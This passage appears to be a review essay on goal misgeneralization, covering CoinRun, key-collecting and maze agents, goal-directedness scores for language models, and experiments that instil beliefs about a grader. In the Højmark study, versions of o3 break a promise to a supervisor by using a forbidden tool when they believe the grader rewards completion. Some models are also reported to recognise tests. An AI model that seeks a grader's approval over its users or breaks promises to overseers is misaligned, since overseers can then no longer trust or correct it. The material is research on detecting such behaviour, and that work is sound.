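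Requiring that the agent be able to pursue the intended goal makes sense if one wants to blame the failure on the agent's goal, because that explanation implies the agent would have succeeded if it had wanted the right thing. The requirement seems too strict as a condition for danger, because an agent that capably pursues a harmful goal does the same damage whether or not it could have pursued a better one.

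### The tuning test

Shah and colleagues define capability as what a system could do after a little tuning, but they did not run this test on their main examples. Instead, they chose cases in which the system visibly keeps its skills, such as dodging monsters or doing arithmetic.

They explain what tuning would involve only for the flight-booking assistant, where it is almost trivial because someone can overwrite the three weights directly. With weights of 1 for cost and 0 for stops and night flights, the assistant picks the most expensive flight, so it is capable of doing that. No choice of weights would make it pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that records them. Even here, they call the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny".

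Some of the experiments come close to a tuning test. The tree-chopping agent eventually learned to chop sustainably, but not quickly. The CoinRun experiments with more varied coin positions trained new agents, so they show that a network of this kind can learn to get the coin, but not how close the misbehaving agent was to doing so. Brown and Young retrain existing agents on a new object, but for 3 million steps, as long as the original training.

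An experimenter could easily test whether the agent that runs past coins is capable. She would continue its training on levels with randomly placed coins and count the steps until it collects 90% of them, then train a new network from scratch to the same standard. If the old agent needed 2 million steps and the new one needed 100 million, it would be reasonable to call the old agent capable.

The CoinRun agent would probably pass, since both tasks consist mostly of jumping gaps and avoiding monsters. But this overlap makes the test rather easy to pass. The agent might have learned to pursue coins during the 2 million steps, or just to recognize them.

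### Whether the agent recognizes the coin

Langosco and colleagues raise this possibility themselves in their introduction, where they write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" somewhere else, and might competently go to the wrong position instead. They offer this as an example of goal misgeneralization. Taken literally, though, it describes a failure of perception, and an agent that doesn't recognize the coin could still have the goal of reaching it.

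The suggestion is plausible because the agent could succeed in training without learning what a coin looks like. It only had to reach the end of the level, where it would touch the coin anyway. Its network might have learned to respond to the whole scene there, a coin beside a wall, and be unable to recognize a coin without the wall.

The existing CoinRun tests do not show which reading is correct. Shah and colleagues' test with an invisible coin showed that the agent wasn't steering by the coin, but both readings predict this result, because an agent can't steer by something it fails to recognize. They also found that new agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. Those agents could clearly recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, but the original agent was trained differently and might not be able to.

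A better experiment would give the original agent a coin that it ought to recognize. The experimenter could copy the usual final scene, with the coin beside its wall, onto a side branch in the middle of the level. She would also need a branch with only the wall. If the agent entered the branch with the coin but not the one without it, that would be good evidence that it wanted coins and had trouble recognizing them elsewhere. If it entered both, the wall would more likely be its target. If it ran past both, only further assumptions about its perception could support the claim that it wants coins.

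The perceptual reading is therefore worth taking seriously only if it specifies a situation in which the agent recognizes a coin and goes after it.

With a system that can read, the experimenter can supply the missing information. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. The method compares a model's success at a task X in three conditions:

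$$\mathrm{Cap}(X;a)=P\bigl(X=1\mid do(A_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)}=a)\bigr).$$

Pa(X) stands for the steps the model must get right before it can do X, such as reading a position off a picture. The experimenter gives the model correct answers to these steps (a = 1), false answers (a = 0) or no answers. If correct answers raise the score a lot, the model was failing at these steps.

In an invented example, a model finds a coin in 30% of trials unaided and in 90% when the experimenter tells it where the coin is. When the experimenter names a wrong place, the model goes there in 85% of trials. The trials with wrong locations may be the most revealing, because the model seems to use whatever information it has, true or false, to look for the coin. We would expect this if its goal were to get the coin and it couldn't see it. If being told the true location had raised its success rate only from 30% to 32%,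 an inability to see the coin would be a poor explanation for its failures.

The model may interpret "the coin is in the top left corner" as a request to go there. The experimenter should therefore also tell it where some irrelevant object is, and check that it doesn't go toward that object. These tests don't work for the CoinRun agent, which sees only the pixels of its game and can't be told where anything is.

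*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for classifying the errors of navigation agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. The method checks an agent's perception, memory, planning and decisions along the route, then identifies which error caused the failure, since an agent can misperceive something and still arrive. This would be useful for studying an agent that misses its coin. But the method assumes that the agent has the goal it was given, and it always traces a failure to one of those four capabilities. If the agent saw correctly and was deliberately heading somewhere else, the method would presumably classify this as an error in planning or decision.

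### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun, the competing explanations predict much the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment is more complicated, because the same agent seems both to pursue the wrong goal and to make a perceptual mistake.

The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and each chest it opens uses up one key. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

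The agent took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though later rewards count for less. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%, a 40-step detour for spare keys cuts the last chest's value to 0.99⁴⁰, or about two thirds, of what it was. The agent is clearly competent at opening chests and finding its way around the maze. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

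As with the tree-chopping agent, a mistaken belief could explain this behavior. In training, an extra key always let the agent open another chest. An agent that wanted chests would also hoard keys if it assumed this was still true.

The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as icons in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these icons, leaving one or more chests unopened. This is a failure of competence even at the proxy goal of collecting keys, since an agent stuck chasing icons isn't collecting any more keys. If having a goal requires near-optimal performance at a task, the agent had no goal in these episodes.

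The agent's pursuit of the key icons is a mistake, but it still seems to be evidence that the agent has the goal of collecting keys. Similarly, when a bird pecks at a painted grape, its mistake is rather good evidence that it likes grapes. The icons appear only when the agent is carrying keys, so each time they distracted it, it already had what it needed to open a chest. The goal of collecting keys explains why it would chase a picture of one, while the goal of opening chests explains this only if we also assume that the agent wanted spare keys.

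A strict competence requirement would exclude this evidence. The requirement works well to prevent attributing goals to aimless behavior, but errors can be informative when they are consistently directed at one kind of object. The icon episodes are too infrequent to be sufficient evidence on their own, but together with the detours for real keys, they make it more likely that the agent is drawn to keys as such.

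### Measuring ability first

Instead of asking whether an agent is competent, one can estimate how well it could do and then see how much of that ability it uses. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this for language models. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

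$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{best score possible with its abilities}-\text{random score}}.$$

The denominator depends on the model's own abilities, so a clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best.

The models had to stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, that is 1 cm, and averaging nine measurements reduces it to about 0.33 cm.

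The experimenters first tested how well a model could measure when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the larger task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, the simulated towers average 17.5 cm and the model's real ones average 16.5 cm. The real towers beat the random ones by 1.5 cm and the simulated towers beat them by 2.5 cm, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Another model might build equally short towers because it measures poorly even when that is its only task. If its simulated towers also average 16.5 cm, it scores 1.

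Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 cm, more than the height of any block in the set. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

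This score separates cases that a plain success rate would lump together. The agent that dies trying to reach the coin could score close to 1, because it does as well as its jumping ability allows. The ordinary CoinRun agent should score close to 0 for the goal "get the coin".

Measuring an agent's competence against random behavior can exaggerate how strongly it pursues a goal. Armstrong and colleagues' trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. Suppose it could have reached 95% by trying, and that random button-pressing gets 5%. Dividing the agent's gain over random by the largest possible gain gives 54.13/90, or 0.60, which suggests that getting coins was a fairly strong goal. If the baseline is instead their simple program that keeps moving right, which got 55.50%, the score falls to 3.63/39.5, or 0.09. The baseline has to be an agent that pursues the proxy goal, in this case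 moving right, because otherwise skill that serves one goal will look like pursuit of the other.

The estimate of ability also has a weakness, because it is based on the model's behavior on the small tasks and is reliable only if the model was trying on them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and argue, plausibly, that short tasks demand less persistence than long ones. But a model that made only a partial effort on both kinds of task would still look fully committed.

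They also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Its developers may have trained it to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model with those aims would have reason to measure each block only once. A low score therefore can't show whether the model pursued its assigned goal weakly or a different goal quite well.

### A distraction on the way to the goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the language model GPT-OSS-20B only had to walk to a marked square on a grid that it could see in full. Its mistakes seem to come mostly from a lack of ability. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

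The model's errors increased steadily with the difficulty of the maze, and there would be no obvious reason for this if the model had been heading for something other than the marked square. Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the model wasn't just favoring one direction, as the CoinRun agent does.

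The researchers had also wanted to hide part of the grid, but the model kept retracing its steps and walking toward known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether a model was failing to pursue the goal or was just bad at mazes.

The useless key, which the model still picked up in 17% of runs, is harder to classify. 75% of the model's wrong moves headed toward the key, which could suggest a strong attraction, but 97.2% of all its moves were optimal, so wrong moves toward the key made up only about 2% of the total. Random errors might also head toward the key up to half the time, because from most squares two of the four directions bring the model closer to it.

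Another maze offers better evidence that the model is drawn to keys. It had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. If the key had no effect on the model's choice and nothing else favored either route, the model would have picked it up about half the time.

The odds of the model taking the key were about 2 to 1 when it required no detour and about 1 to 5 when it did. The mazes also differed in other ways, and the model succeeded far less often in the one with two routes, so the drop may not reflect a weak desire for keys. By Shah and colleagues' standard, a 17% pickup rate is far too low to count as pursuing keys.

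The model may also have misunderstood what the key was for. Its prompt still explained how keys open doors and stressed that the model must pick up the key before opening a door. Arghal and colleagues suspect that associations from training, such as keys meaning progress in games, compete with the goal in the prompt.

"Distraction" is probably the best word for now, because it doesn't imply that the model has a desire or a false belief. Two changes to the experiment would help to decide between those two explanations. If the prompt misled the model, deleting the explanation of keys and doors should greatly reduce the pickups. If the detour is gradually made longer, a model with a mild liking for keys should eventually stop collecting them, while one that thought it needed the key should get it however far away it was.

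## Whether experiments can show which goal it is

An experimenter can see that an agent is competently pursuing some goal without knowing which goal it is. Langosco and colleagues admit that goals other than "go right" could explain their CoinRun agent's behavior. It might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall, since every training level ended at one. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the examples of goal misgeneralization available at the time sparse and "open to interpretation". Later experiments have ruled out some interpretations, but none has established a single goal as the only explanation.

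### The wall and the critic

The agent went through the permeable end wall in all 114 runs, which is evidence against the wall being its goal. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because an agent that stopped at the wall even 3% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of never stopping in 114 runs.

The test is strong evidence against "reach the wall and stay there" but weaker evidence against "approach walls". In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it never had to learn to stop. A network that had learned to approach tall walls might also keep pressing right after reaching one. A mirror-image level, with the character starting on the right and the wall on the left, would test "approach walls" more directly, if the agent could still play in it.

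Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, whose estimates of future reward guide the actor's training. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they traced which parts of the image most affected the estimate at the end of the level, the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, but the actor walked straight on.

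Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic and the actor learned different proxy goals. The critic's was reaching the wall, and the actor's was moving right. On a behavioral account, the agent's goal has to be the actor's, because only the actor chooses moves, and the critic's output no longer affects them once training is over.

It is also doubtful that the critic has the wall as a goal. The critic predicts reward, and in training the reward always came beside the end wall. A high estimate near the wall therefore looks more like a mistaken belief that reward is near than a desire for walls. That error could still matter if training resumed, because the critic's estimates would influence what the actor learned next.

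### From one pair of objects to 276

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. They took this to mean that the agent went by color rather than shape. But an agent that liked gems or avoided red would make the same choices.

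The number of different behaviors the possible goals produce limits how much a single test of this kind can reveal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) proves that behavior can distinguish goals only if they lead to different behavior. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviors, watching the agent yields at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the hundred goals were equally likely to begin with, the best such test would leave about fifty. Identifying the goal would take at least seven two-outcome tests.

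Brown and Young ran hundreds of such tests on each of their 108 maze agents, which learned to find an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve of the agents learned to find one object each. The other 96 were copies of these twelve that went through a second stage of training on a red or black object.

The experimenters then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training. This gave 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each.

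They wanted to know whether an agent's choices were coherent, in the sense that one score per object could account for them. If objects A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the model predicts that the agent will choose A with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

For example, suppose an agent's score for a red cross is 1 point higher than its score for a blue ring, which is 1 point higher than its score for a black plus. The model predicts that the agent will choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, and the ring over the plus 73% of the time. It must then also predict that the agent will choose the cross over the plus 88% of the time. If the agent had the first two preferences but usually chose the plus over the cross, no set of scores could fit all three.

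Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every pair. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, although nothing in training required its choices to fit such scores.

This is better evidence of a goal than one striking test, mainly because it could easily have failed. An observer can always find a goal that fits an agent's choice of a yellow gem. With 276 pairs and only 24 scores, the observer has far less freedom. The held-out pairs were also not used to choose the scores, so they provide a test that was missing when Dennett attributed a goal to a lectern.

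The scores do not show why the agent prefers one object to another. If its network detects crosses from farther away than rings, it will reach crosses first, and a high score for crosses will predict this. The same ranking could come from a rule such as "move toward whatever looks most like a cross", which does not refer to a goal. Coherent choices are therefore predictable, but they do not show whether the trained network is an agent or a device in Orseau and colleagues' sense. The experiment was also limited to one network design, one kind of maze and one training run per agent.

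Across agents trained on a single object, shape mattered more than color, with the cross the most influential shape and black the least influential color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem. The results don't contradict each other, because the agents and objects differed, but one pair of objects is not enough to infer that maze agents in general go by color.

### Using the training history

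Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. An agent that first learned to find crosses might still favor crosses after learning to find something else. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's new feature. An observer who assumed that each agent pursued whatever it last learned to find would have made avoidable mistakes.

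Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from this history alone. Their model calculates each object's value by summing the values of its features, and simulates how training would change these values. Training on one object raises its value, and some of the increase spreads to other objects that share its features. The amount that spreads depends on how strongly the network responds to each feature.

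Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's sensitivity is 2 for shape and 1 for color, features don't otherwise influence one another, and all values start at zero. The model squares these sensitivities, so shape accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the value an agent learns to place on a red cross. A blue cross then gets 80% of the red cross's value and a red ring gets 20%, so the model predicts that an agent trained only on red crosses will choose the blue cross over the red ring.

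The full model used the same 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model may not yet capture how order matters.

This approach could help with the problem of priors. Langosco and colleagues found it hard to say how likely each goal was before watching the agent, and a model of how training produces goals would estimate this probability. The estimate would have to come from other, similar agents, and the present model works for colored shapes in a maze, which is a very different setting from a language model's.

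### The same behavior from different beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that always does what it believes will best serve its goal. They assume that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are accurate in the training environment. Two such agents can still have different beliefs about what would happen in other environments.

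In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its goal is for patients to recover. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and no one can observe which type a patient is.

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
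| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose doctors want to use the AI with patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. But types 2, 3 and 5 have never had a blood pressure of 1, so the data don't show how they would respond.

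Under one possible set of beliefs, with the drug, types 3 and 5 would recover with treatment 1, and none of the three would recover with treatment 0. Overall, treatment 1 would then work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under another set, all three would recover with treatment 0 and none with treatment 1, so treatment 0 would work for 80% of patients and treatment 1 for 40%. Both sets of beliefs fit the table exactly, but they lead to different choices of treatment.

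Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can still rule out a choice. The comparison is simple when, as here, the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure. Among all patients, 40% have a blood pressure of 1 and recover with treatment 1, while 20% have a blood pressure of 1 and recover with treatment 0, so treatment 1 has a known lead of 20 percentage points. Outcomes for the other 60% of patients are unknown. They might all recover only with treatment 0, or all recover only with treatment 1, so the AI might believe that treatment 1 is anywhere from 40 points worse to 80 points better.

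An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if treatment 1's known lead is larger than the unknown share:

$$P_1(\text{pressure }1,\text{ recovers})-P_0(\text{pressure }1,\text{ recovers})>1-P(\text{pressure }1).$$

The observer can rule out a choice only if the new situation was already common in training and the other choice did clearly better there. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and 70% of them recovered with treatment 1 and 50% with treatment 0. Treatment 1's known lead would be 18 points, which is more than the 10% of patients who are unknown, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. If only 80% had a blood pressure of 1, the lead would be 16 points and the unknown share 20%, so the observer could not be sure. If half the training cases or fewer were in the new situation, no result could rule anything out.

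The example also shows how easily an observer could attribute the wrong goal. With the second set of beliefs, an AI that cared only about recovery would switch to treatment 0 once patients started taking the drug. An observer who saw the switch might suspect that the AI had never cared about recovery. Shah and colleagues raised this possibility informally with their tree-chopping agent, and here it follows from a setup with five types of patient and two treatments.

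These results assume that the observer knows the AI's goal and has seen what happens with both treatments. Bellot and colleagues find that if the AI might instead be pursuing a proxy, and the observer assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, he can infer nothing about the AI's choices in the new situation. If he knows that the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient recovers by the doctors' measure, he can infer only that the AI doesn't consider treatment 1 more than 64 points worse. When he knew the goal, that limit was 40 points.

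Observing the agent in more environments helps, because each new one can rule out some beliefs. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent is told only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier behavior can rule out any choice.

### What a free choice of experiments can achieve

Amin and Singh, however, proved that an experimenter who can design any environment can identify an agent's reward function, which seems to imply that experiments can show which goal an agent has. With 100 states, about 21 rounds of experiments would be enough to identify the reward function to a precision of one part in a hundred.

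The two results are compatible because they assume different things about the agent. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment, so it never acts on a mistaken belief about how that environment works. In the strongest version of their result, the experimenter also sees what the agent would do in every state. Bellot and colleagues allow the agent to be wrong about the new environment, which alone is enough to make its choices ambiguous.

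Amin and Singh also study a weaker experimenter, who can only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10 points to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. They tried many ways of guessing these values from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 points on some square. The experimenter did better by choosing each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. This strategy is provably close to the best available if the experimenter can use somewhat more mazes.

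A CoinRun experimenter can also move walls and coins freely, but she can't count on the network to behave optimally in every level. The levels that best separate two goals are often the ones least like the training levels, where the agent is most likely to break down. If it does, she learns nothing about its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises a similar doubt about language models, which are unlikely to meet Amin and Singh's assumptions. The theorem is still useful for designing tests, because it shows how much an experimenter gains by choosing each test based on the result of the last.

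### Changing what the agent believes

If an agent's behavior is ambiguous because its beliefs are unknown, an experimenter might try to set those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did this in July 2026 with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the models aimed to satisfy the automated grader that scored them or the people they were supposed to serve.

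The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred. In one set, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while the leadership wanted single ones. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies couldn't imitate an example. If the model follows the grader, each copy should use the quotation marks it believes the grader rewards, so the two copies should use different ones.

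Putting the two parties in conflict was important because a model can serve one party by following another's wishes if it believes that they agree. In early trials, the researchers taught models about only one party's preference, and the models changed their behavior by about the same amount whichever party it was. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

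They also had reasons not to put the preferences in the prompt. A model might not believe a strange claim it had just read, such as that a company's leaders insist on a particular style of quotation mark. It might also realize it was being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code in the user's style.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training. They note that the original model already favored the grader and that this version had moved toward users. This explanation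 is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better for measuring how a model has changed than for identifying which party it tries to please.

The most striking results come from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the work. The documents for this task described a conflict between honesty and completing tasks.

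| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the change in belief roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise, from 0.32 to 0.67. For the late version, it multiplied them by almost 70, from 0.10 to 6.7. Between the two conditions, the leadership's supposed preference always changed in the opposite direction to the grader's, so a model that served the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. On the programming tasks, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

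Moving a coin changes the agent's surroundings, but the experimenter must still guess how the agent interprets them. This method keeps the task the same and changes only the model's belief, so a difference in behavior shows how the model acts on that belief. It also works for goals that have no location, such as the grader's approval and the developers' wishes, which an experimenter can't place at opposite ends of a maze.

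Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. It compares only the parties that the researchers thought to include, and some other influence might be stronger than all of them. A model that doesn't react may be indifferent to the grader, or it may not have remembered the documents while it worked. The additional training may also have changed more than the intended belief, and more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

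The results also don't show whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. Both kinds of model would follow the grader in these experiments. One way to distinguish them would be to instill a further belief, that the grader's scores no longer have any consequences. A model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

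### Evidence from inside the network

Looking inside a network can reveal beliefs that the experimenter would otherwise have to guess or instill. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates showed that part of the network treated the end wall as a sign of reward. No one could have learned this from watching the agent run through the wall.

Arghal and colleagues tried to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's internal map of the grid it was moving through. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were right about 70 to 75% of the time. On average, they placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions, but they often missed walls. Accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its next move to 60% afterward, perhaps because choosing a move mattered more by then than keeping a map of the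 grid.

The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given this blurry map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. This suggests that the model was often trying to reach the target but was mistaken about where things were, an explanation that behavior alone can't establish.

The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a map with random errors would also make some wrong moves look right. The recovered map also predicted the model's moves less well overall, with about 82.5% of them optimal on the map and about 87% on the real grid. One would expect an accurate record of what the model believed to predict the moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information by forcing a vague location into a single square. When they allowed several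 possible locations, more of the moves counted as optimal, but any longer list of targets would tend to have that effect.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the target or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. The researchers could alter its behavior only by changing all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its answer. They therefore leave open whether the recovered map helps cause the model's behavior.

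Højmark and colleagues cite stronger causal evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. Researchers there found an internal representation of the grader. When they suppressed this representation's influence during training tasks, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the model was using the representation, even when its written reasoning didn't mention the grader.

Even evidence that a model keeps track of the grader doesn't identify the model's goal. A model that wants to help its users may also keep track of the grader, just as an honest student may think about what the examiner is looking for. To learn whether the model serves the users or the grader, an experimenter would still have to test it where helping the users and satisfying the grader require different actions.

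## Whether calling it misgeneralization assumes the designer's goal is the natural one

An experimenter who knows exactly which goal an agent pursues still has to decide whether that goal is wrong, and the word "misgeneralization" assumes that it is. The word suggests a mistake in reasoning, like that of a child who learns "walked" and "talked" and then says "goed". The child is wrong because English already has a past tense for "go". It is less clear what makes an agent wrong when it has only found coins at the right-hand end of a level and keeps moving to the right.

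Langosco and colleagues took the word "misgeneralization" from Shah's group. Their earlier term, "objective robustness failure", still appears in their appendix, where they label one of the scripted gridworld paths "OR Failure". That term wasn't ideal either, because the objective that best described the CoinRun agent, going right, was extremely robust. They also mention an older term, "reward-result gap", from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others. It refers to the difference between the objective designers train a model on and the one the model appears to optimize, without implying that either is the natural continuation of the other.

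### Condoms and the concept of fitness

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the newer name in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He compares two imaginary AIs that both seem in training to want to make people happy. They tell jokes, buy flowers and listen to people's troubles. One does care about something like happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases, so when it becomes powerful it locks people in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates. The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance out into kind behavior under the conditions of training. When it gains more power, the balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with people.

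Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both AIs, but especially for the one with the mixture, which he compares to humans. Natural selection favored primates with high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means that their genes spread well through their own offspring and those of their relatives. Humans wanted things like food and sex, and in earlier conditions those desires spread their genes. When humans later invented condoms, they were not wrongly extending a concept of genetic fitness to a world with contraception, because no such concept had been guiding them.

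He also worries that people who think the problem is a faulty concept may expect smarter AIs to outgrow it, since GPT-4 could already explain why drugging people in cells shouldn't count as making them happy. But an AI can understand what people mean by happiness and still not care about it.

A commenter on Soares's post doubted that his two cases were really different, since both AIs have the wrong goal and whether a goal looks like one clean concept or a mixture depends on the terms used to describe it. But the two AIs could behave differently. An AI that cared only about its own odd version of happiness would give up energy and memory whenever doing so produced more of that happiness, while an AI with the mixture sometimes wouldn't.

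A co-author on the CoinRun paper replied that the AI with the faulty concept isn't a case of goal misgeneralization. If its designers reward it for making people happy and it does so in a horrible way, it still does well on the training objective, so the designers specified the reward badly. The co-author would keep the term for the AI with the mixture of goals, the case Soares thinks it fits worst.

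The CoinRun agent may be a little like Soares's mixture. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than such a policy would. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent's behavior, though probably only a little, since the agent generally ran past it.

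Another commenter, whom the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes addresses as Joe, made a separate objection in the same thread. He thought the word "misgeneralization" suggested too strongly that there was "some natural correct generalization". This objection doesn't depend on whether the agent has the relevant concept. An agent with a clear concept of coins could still extend its training in many ways, and Joe's point is that none of them is correct by nature. Soares's objection would stand even if Joe were wrong. If there were only one proper way to apply the concept of genetic fitness to a world with condoms, primates still wouldn't have misapplied it, because they weren't applying it.

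### Green, grue and going right

Joe's objection resembles a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman then defined a new word, *grue*, which applies to anything that is examined before a certain future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, which predicts that those first examined after t will be blue.

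The definition of "grue" mentions a time, which makes the word look like a trick. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t and green otherwise) would have the same objection to "green", because he would have to define it as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman concluded that nothing in logic favors "green". We prefer to make predictions with it because we have a long record of doing so, which he called being better entrenched.

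CoinRun has much the same structure as Goodman's grue problem, since its training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go right". But the color of an emerald dug up after time t settles whether "green" or "grue" gave the correct prediction, while testing the CoinRun agent shows only what it does, not what it ought to do. There is therefore even less basis in nature for favoring the designer's goal than for favoring "green".

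The other difference is that "go right" is an ordinary goal. The real counterpart of "grue" would be "get the coin until testing begins, then go right", which nobody proposes even though it fits everything the agent did in training and in the test.

Some goals may still come more naturally to a network than others. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a post that grew out of a summer-school discussion, suggests that training tends to select simple goals. Going to the end of the level should take fewer parameters to encode than picking up the coin and going to the end. The remaining parameters can take any value, so more settings of the network produce the simpler behavior. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible settings, while fixing two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to find. The same reasoning would favor "collect shields and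 apples" in Monster Gridworld over a goal that depends on whether monsters remain.

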